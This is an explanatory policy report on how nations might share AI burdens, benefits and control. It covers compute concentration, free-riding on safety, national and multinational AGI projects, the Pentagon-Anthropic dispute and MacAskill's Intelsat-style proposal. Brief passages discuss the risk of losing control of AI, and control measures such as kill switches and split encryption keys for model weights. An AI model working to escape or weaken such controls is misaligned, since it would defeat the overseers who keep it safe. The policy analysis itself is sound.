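# Dividing Responsibility for AI Among Nations, and Who Should Control AI Built for the Common Good

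## What is being shared, and who holds advanced AI now

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects people in almost every country, but companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of the leading general-purpose systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists set up by the UN General Assembly, reported this in its *Preliminary Report*, along with an estimate that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. This mismatch raises the questions of whether nations should divide responsibility for developing AI or each pursue their own programme, and who should control an AI system that serves everyone.

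Governments disagree about how to divide responsibility for AI and who should control AI built for the common good, partly because the phrase "sharing AI" is used loosely. It can mean sharing the cost of making AI safe, the finished product, the income from it, or control over what it does. A government may welcome one of these and refuse the rest.

### How companies build and run advanced AI

A present-day AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text, images and code and gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts the material well. Further rounds of practice and feedback shape how the model behaves. Anyone with the finished weights and the necessary computers can copy the model, run it or train it further. Deployment means making the model available to users.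 A company can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, which makes the model closed, or proprietary. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight.

Training and running a model both take computing power, which the industry calls compute. It comes from specialised chips, which companies link together by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed as much electricity as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

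AI models need compute after training as well as during it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half to serve its users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A country given the weights of an excellent model would still need chips and electricity for as long as its people used it.

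Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. Much of the debate between states also concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, although authors differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify.

### Responsibility, burdens, benefits and control

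Responsibility for AI can be backward-looking, for harm already done, or forward-looking, for bringing about a good result. If a company's AI system disables a hospital network in another country, somebody has to establish who caused the damage, who was at fault and who pays. Forward-looking responsibility falls on whoever ought to ensure that powerful AI arrives safely and benefits people in many countries. They can bear it without having done anything wrong, and being able to help may be enough.

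A small country that has never trained a frontier model owes no one compensation for such a model's failures, but it may still have a duty to stop criminals on its territory from misusing one. The proposal to divide responsibility for AI among nations is mostly about forward-looking duties like this one. Responsibility for past actions also matters, because some people think those who created a danger should do the most to remove it.

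Countries can share the burdens of AI, its benefits, or control over it. Burdens are what a country contributes or gives up so that AI is developed safely, such as money, compute and research. Giving up something a country could have built is also a burden, though it is easy to overlook because it appears in no budget. Benefits are access to AI, resources for using it, or income from it. Control is the power to decide what happens to the system. A party can have one of these without the others. A government that agrees not to train a certain model takes on a burden and may receive nothing in return, while another may get free access but no vote. A pension fund with shares in an AI company draws income from it but has almost no influence over what the company trains.

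### Control as five decisions

Control over AI consists of smaller powers. For example, the health ministries of three small countries might jointly order an AI medical assistant in their shared language from a foreign company, which runs it on rented servers.

| Decision | What its holder settles | Who holds it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for, and what it must not do | The three ministries together |
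| Training | Which data, how much compute and which safeguards go into the model | The company |
| Access | Who may use the system, and on what terms | Each ministry, for its own clinics |
| Changes | Whether and how to retrain or update the model | The company |
| Shutdown | When the system stops running | The cloud firm that owns the servers, and in practice its government |

The ministries could call the assistant theirs with some justification, since they chose what it does and who uses it. But they could not keep it running if the cloud firm's government banned the service, or stop the company from replacing the model with one that handles their language worse.

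If the company handed over the weights, the ministries could retrain the model themselves, and if they also ran it on their own servers, they could decide when to shut it down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates outsiders' control as none over a proprietary model, medium over an open-weight model, and maximum only in the rare case where the whole development process is open. The panel calls the developer's ability to prevent misuse "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models. Once the weights are out, that ability is almost nil, because anyone can retrain the model for malicious ends. Giving many countries more control therefore removes one means of keeping AI safe, and a proposal for shared control has to specify who will take over preventing misuse.

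Governments already fight over individual decisions about AI, such as who gets access to models and what they are used for. In June 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Three days later he signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Neither document gives the government a say in how companies train their models. Few other governments have this kind of leverage. Larger countries can try to regulate the big companies, while smaller ones may have to accept decisions made elsewhere, as the UN's trade and development body warned in UNCTAD's *Technology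 and Innovation Report 2025* (2025).

### Who holds advanced AI now

According to the UN panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China produced 35, and those elsewhere produced 13. Private firms made 91% of these models.

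The compute figures come from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues assembled, which ends in early 2025, so they are older than the panel's 2026 date suggests. The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is broadly representative. It records where each machine is located, but the users may be elsewhere because many owners rent out capacity over the internet. In the same data, companies' share of capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 and the public sector's fell below 20%, which directly affects what governments can do alone.

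The distribution of chips is even more lopsided when they are counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading US owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent, so China's real position is somewhat better, though unlikely to be close to parity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* put the capacity of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

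The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that build the leading models. Epoch AI's median estimates are that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges around the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that their order is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most advanced developers in the world, rent nearly all of this hardware, in Anthropic's case from Google and Amazon.

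Even the United States does not control the whole AI supply chain. The UN panel lists three steps at which one supplier has 80% or more of the world market: the American company Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. A government outside the two leading countries may therefore control something that every frontier developer needs, even if it has no frontier developer of its own.

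The models spread much faster than the hardware. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese-language summary of his analysis, he counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a fixed index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi was about 93 days behind the first closed model to score as high as it did, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind when it was released.

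Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These estimates all compare publicly available models, and a company's unreleased models may be further ahead.

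Open models are a few months behind the best closed ones only for users with enough hardware to run the largest of them. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also estimated a gap of about four months in September 2026, but the weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model of any size scored three points below the closed leader, while the best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Supply is also uncertain, because countries that rely on open models depend mostly on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Of the ten models that developers used most in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,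 eight were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

### Why safety invites free riding and access does not

Economists call something a public good when nobody can shut others out of it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Avoiding a catastrophe caused by advanced AI fits this description fairly well. If a few states fund the research and take the precautions that prevent one, the states that contributed nothing are just as safe from it. This tempts every state to free ride, or benefit without contributing.

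Suppose ten countries can each spend 3 units on AI safety, and each country's contribution is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten. If all pay, each spends 3 and gets 10, a gain of 7. A country that stays out while the other nine pay gets 9 and spends nothing, so it does better by 2 and is tempted to let the others pay. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains. In general, with *n* countries, a cost *c* to the contributor and a benefit *b* to each country, this problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because a contribution then costs the contributor more than it gets back but less than the group gains.

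The model is crude in ways that matter for AI. A very large country may gain so much from safety that its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost (*b* > *c* for that country), and then it will contribute regardless of what others do. This could ease the problem, since so much compute is in the United States. In the model, contributions also add up, whereas some dangers depend on the least careful developer. If nine countries contain a dangerous system and the tenth lets one loose, all ten suffer, and extra spending by the nine may not help much. The nine would need a way to check on the tenth. Safety is also not worth the same to every country. The UN panel considers the global South especially exposed to the misuse of AI, because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

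Access to AI is different because it can be withheld from those who do not pay. A company can refuse a customer, and a government can forbid an export. Open-weight models are the exception, since published weights cannot be taken back and the model becomes close to a public good for anyone with the machines to run it. Military advantage is even further from a public good, because it disappears once all rivals share it. States thus have reason to spend too little on common safety while spending heavily on getting ahead. But a group of countries can also use access as a bargaining tool by offering it only to those who help pay for safety. Many governments want access above all. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's first global dialogue on AI, in July 2026, governments were the only group to put building up countries' capacity first, while most other groups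 put safety first.

UNCTAD uses "public good" differently from economists. When it calls for AI as a public good, it is stating a policy aim, that AI should be accessible, equitable and beneficial for all. A closed model that a company sells by subscription does not meet the economists' definition, however many people find it useful.

### Four positions

Supporters of national control want each country to build and control its own AI as far as it can, so that no foreign government or company can cut off its access or make decisions for it. Those who favour a joint project want a group of states to pay for and oversee one development programme together and share its results. Advocates of a body open to every state argue that because AI affects all countries, all of them should have a seat where governments decide its rules and how to distribute its benefits. Proponents of wide international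 ownership would leave development to companies but spread the shares in those companies across many countries, so that the income, and perhaps some of the votes, reach people far from where the companies are based.

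## The case for each nation building and controlling its own AI

National control would change less than the other three positions. Companies in the United States and China already build most frontier models under their own governments' laws. Supporters want governments to keep that authority, and the more ambitious ones want governments to direct the development of advanced AI themselves.

### Why governments want their own AI

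One argument for national control is that voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, and courts can overrule it. Neither has such power over the staff of an international agency, and some of the governments directing that agency would not answer to voters. This accountability argument is weaker for states without free elections. Even in a democracy, it depends on voters finding out what their government does with AI, which is difficult when the uses are classified.

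Governments also fear that rivals will cheat. If two states agree not to train models beyond a certain capability, each does best by breaking the agreement in secret while the other keeps it. A government that doubts it could catch the other side may prefer to keep building. The strength of this argument depends on how easily cheating can be hidden. Data centres for the largest training runs use as much electricity as a city's homes and are hard to conceal. It is much easier to hide better algorithms or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

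International bodies are also slow. UN member states committed in 2024 to a global dialogue on AI, held the first session in July 2026 and will hold the second in May 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues, the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. They also cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the two sessions. A national executive can at least set shorter deadlines. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI gave agencies 30 or 60 days for almost every task.

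Others stress that competition drives progress. Private firms build nearly all notable AI models, and rivalry gives them a reason to improve quickly, but also to cut corners on safety. Having several competing suppliers at home also protects a government, because no single company can dictate terms to it.

The most influential argument in Washington is that it is safer for a democracy to lead in AI than for a dictatorship to. A dictator with much stronger AI than anyone else could monitor the whole population, coerce other countries and stay in power with the cooperation of fewer people. In a democracy, elections, courts and the press can restrain a government with the same technology. The argument assumes that these restraints would survive very powerful AI, which is uncertain.

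### The proposal for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument for a democratic lead in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, which was his bar for AGI. He argued that such models could then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence, and that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades crushed a large Iraqi army.

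Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to formal nationalisation. The leading researchers would work in secure facilities, because he believed China would otherwise steal the weights and key algorithms.

He argued that a large lead helps safety, because a country two years ahead can spend several months fixing a dangerous model and still be first, while one two months ahead cannot. He also wanted the leading country to bring close democratic allies into the work and share the peaceful benefits with a wider group of countries if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves.

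In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the goods that AI development needs. It defined AGI more strictly than Aschenbrenner did, as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

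Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a "US National Project" based on accounts by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They oppose the idea, as they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. But they acknowledge that one authority could impose safeguards on all frontier work in the country and that fewer people would have access to dangerous models, so they rate the risk of misuse as low.

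They rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad regime as high. The project would have to stay ahead and keep its own systems under control, then turn its technical lead into a decisive one without provoking a war, and avoid a power grab at home. The ratings are judgements with no calculation behind them, but the list is a useful test because failure at almost any point would make the plan fail.

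Staying ahead already looks difficult, since China's best open-weight model trails the best closed models by only about three months. A public lead that short leaves little time for caution. Aschenbrenner's proposal for a single national project also conflicts with the argument from competition, because it would end much of the rivalry between American companies that helped create the lead.

### What US policy became

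The US government has not set up such a project. It leaves development to companies and tries to secure their products for its own use.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), is mostly about cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and the defence of secret networks, is to run a classified assessment of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations. Its director then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Only these models fall under the voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' early access. Developers may work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get access next. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance for new models. Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not specify what officials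 should evaluate during the 30 days. The order also gives the government's standards institute only a consultative role.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He called for a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. Agencies must buy from multiple suppliers and make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

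The closest NSPM-11 comes to a Manhattan Project is an order to plan high-security AI computing facilities commissioned by the government, if Congress provides the money. Trump also ruled out using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

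The third part of the policy is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the founding signatories in December 2025 as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined soon after (Hudson Institute, 2026). Ten more members joined around a summit in June 2026, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

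Pax Silica members sign a non-binding declaration on supply chains and economic security. A separate statement on AI opportunities had 35 signatories by August. Governments that sign it commit to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Pax Silica gives its members a place in the supply chain, but companies still make the decisions about training models. The State Department plans to fund three agreements under the initiative, worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed shipments through Panama. Together, the three would cover only a small fraction of the cost of one leading supercomputer.

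The Netherlands, home of ASML, is a member of Pax Silica, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. With Nvidia in the United States, the group therefore connects all three steps of the chip supply chain at which one company dominates the world market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some people call it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in that supply chain, while the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than about chips. Either way, the leading country's "national" AI depends on the cooperation of several others.

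### Sovereignty for smaller states, and what it costs

Smaller states make a different argument for national AI, usually under the name of sovereignty. Few of them expect to lead, but they want to avoid depending on foreign companies, which can raise prices or withdraw a model, or be forced to by their own governments. Trump's embargo on Anthropic's latest models in mid-2026 showed that this risk was real. Governments also worry about storing health or tax records on servers that fall under another country's laws. And a company that trains its models for the largest markets has little reason to make them good at Romansh or Khmer, or familiar with the law of a small country.

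Several countries have acted on this argument. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on more than 1,000 languages. Singapore has supported SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of South-East Asia, and the Dutch government put €13.5 million into a Dutch-language model called GPT-NL.

None of these projects matches the most advanced models, and the cost of training explains much of the gap. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had cost about $40 million to train, counting only the share of the hardware's price that the training used up. They also found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a leading model in 2027 would cost about $1.3 billion, nearly a hundred times the Dutch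 grant.

The cost of a single training run probably understates the difficulty. A developer also pays for experiments that fail, for staff whom American companies compete to hire, and for the computers that serve users afterwards, and it must repeat this spending for the next model. A rich middle-sized state could afford one such training run, but keeping up would require a large and permanent programme, and the chips would still come from Nvidia or one of a few other firms.

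A cheaper form of sovereignty is to adapt an existing open-weight model and run it on domestic computers. The government then controls everything except the original training, though it still relies on foreign companies to keep publishing good models. Being about three months behind the frontier hardly matters for a tax office's chatbot, but it matters more in cyber defence, where attackers may be using the strongest models available. There is therefore a strong case for countries to have their own computers, skills and adapted models, but not for every small state to train its own frontier model, because the cost is too high.

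### Whether the government or the company controls a "national" AI

A government might not control the AI built by frontier companies in its own country. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought this problem before American courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines can kill without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued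 that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He then designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

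Hegseth's position applies the accountability argument at home. Voters elected the president who commands the armed forces, but they did not elect Anthropic's managers. A commander also has to know that a system will work when the order comes. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government, but he argued that the technology could not safely handle some uses. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help with the change.

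On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. On the question of control, she found that once Anthropic had delivered the military version of Claude, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model, shut it down or enforce its own terms by technical means. She also found that the Pentagon could test every new version before using it.

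The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company manipulates its model when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motives, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

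By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military model after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive manipulation, and warned that the government could now label any contractor a threat for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that cuts off a customer for unpaid bills would also count as a threat.

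Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

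For now, the Pentagon chooses how to use the models it runs and can stop using them at any time, while the company decides how to train them. The government influences training mainly by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but the appeals judges noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company that rich can afford to lose even a very large government customer.

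The dispute also complicates the argument that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei, who wants them to stay ahead, called in January 2026 for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". If American law already prevented such abuses, "all lawful uses" would be a sufficient limit. If the law has not kept up with AI, Anthropic's contract was filling a gap, but poorly, because the Pentagon can buy from a less scrupulous supplier. Only Congress could set a limit that binds both the government and every supplier.

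### The people outside the country

Most of the people who use AI live outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Under national control, they have no vote on how the leading country's government uses AI or what it allows companies to build. Even the safeguards in the American dispute offer little to a person in Kenya or Germany. Anthropic's contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and the privacy protections that Trump cited in NSPM-11 are those of American citizens.

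Defenders of national control can reasonably reply that every state can regulate AI on its own soil. Foreigners have no vote on American car safety rules, but their own governments decide which cars may use their roads. The European Union already regulates AI this way through its AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Separate rules also let countries make different choices, for example about children's use of chatbots, and learn from each other's mistakes.

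The reply works well for products that people buy and use at home, but less well when the harm starts abroad. A country can ban a dangerous model from its market, but the ban will not stop a criminal in another country from using the model to attack its hospitals, and market rules do not bind a foreign army.

A country's power to regulate AI companies also depends on the size of its market. A company would be much more reluctant to leave the European Union, with its 450 million people, than a country of five million. Even the EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The 35 governments that signed the AI statement under Pax Silica have promised to favour growth over strict rules, and those that depend on American chips and models have a practical reason to keep that promise. Domestic regulation also comes after a company has chosen what to train and how.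 To have a say in that choice, a country outside the United States and China would need to build frontier models itself or share in a programme that does.

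## The case for a joint project run by a group of states

In a joint project, several governments pay for and oversee one AI development programme. Supporters want to keep any single country from controlling the most powerful AI, reduce the pressure to race, and share a cost that is rising quickly.

### Why several governments would build AI together

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that whoever first builds AGI will have to decide whom it obeys, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other states and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would in effect be a world government, although nobody had chosen it for that role. If it answered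 to one country, a single leader could turn it into a dictatorship, but if several governments held real power over it, the others could resist such an attempt.

This matters much less if AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep up. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's main proposal for a joint project, has become more hesitant about it since his first draft. In footnotes to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now thinks it more likely that the acceleration will be modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what people intend.

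A joint project could reduce racing by replacing several competing programmes with one. It might also get far enough ahead of outsiders to pause for a few months to fix a dangerous model. But most proposals unite the United States with its allies, which are not its main competitors in AI. Such a project would end the race between American companies, while the race with China would continue unless China joined or the project's lead became very large.

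The strength of the cost argument depends on which forecast is right. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from a cost of about $480 million for training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. It projects that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. At the same growth rate, the leading run of 2030 would cost about $38 billion. MacAskill expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives a figure in between, estimating that the computers and power for a leading training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. A rich country could afford $38 billion, although a programme needs many training runs, but almost no government could afford $1 trillion alone.

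### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill set out his proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He made it very concrete so that people could criticise it, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

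The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to chip production. Taiwan is even more essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy into the project.

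The governing board would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill accepts that because the project would gain a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10^27 of them is about 50 times the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4. The board could change this threshold as algorithms improve. Members would also have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The draft treaty therefore requires a license for training above the threshold, although MacAskill's own summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the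 project.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they respected the training limit and did not attack members. In return, they would get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them.

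The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. Countries in good standing appear to receive their 10% without investing, so the investors would have to cover that share, and the United States would pay closer to 58% of the total.

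### How the votes would work

Votes follow equity and ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. MacAskill intends this, because he thinks real influence over a few important decisions can give the allies most of the benefit, and that American control of everything else would make the project faster and more acceptable in Washington.

Important decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company develops the AI, what limits to put on its values, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. The United States can always block one, because everyone else together holds 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, however small they are.

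When all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision. The eight allied founders hold 15, which brings the total to 67%, just above the required 66.7%. If even one ally with more than a third of a point voted no, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group. It might find them easily, since a rich Gulf monarchy that bought 15% of the equity could supply as many votes as all eight allies.

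The allies' position gets much weaker if some of the equity carries no vote. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. MacAskill does not settle whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, though he lists influence over decisions as a members-only benefit.

| Which equity carries no vote | US share of the votes | Share of all nine founders | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
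|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 67.0% | 14.7 |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | 8.0 |
| The 23% for sale, if companies buy it all | 67.5% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Both | 77.6% | 100% | 0 |

The United States holds 52 of the 100 points, so it has two thirds of the votes by itself once 22 points carry no vote. This could happen from the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States starts with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%.

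The only remaining check on the United States would then be the rule that a minimum number of founders must agree, so it would still need the support of five allies. MacAskill left this rule out of the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could decide the AI's values, deploy it and rewrite the treaty without any ally's agreement. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main proposal includes the rule.

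### What happened to the original Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T wanted to build its own satellite system, but American officials expected that system to serve mostly rich countries. They preferred a global network that would win influence in the developing world. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build such a network with other nations.

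No ally had put much pressure on Washington to share, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. The United States had the money and technology to launch the satellites alone. But it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and a system imposed by one superpower would have been poor propaganda.

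American officials negotiated with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, and kept the talks out of the UN because they feared Soviet delays and a rule of one vote per country. The interim agreement was ready in August 1964, two years after the act. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes depended on each member's expected use of the satellite system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The treaty's annex, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives 61.0%, which fits the minimum better. Later members could take up to 17% in total, with existing members' shares shrinking in proportion,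 so the American share could fall to 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%. Starting from 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, less than a majority.

On fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite, the budget and the rates charged to users, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed allies with 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the committee was deadlocked after 60 days over the satellites, budget, contracts or launches for the first network, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with the support of those three countries, even if every European member objected. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

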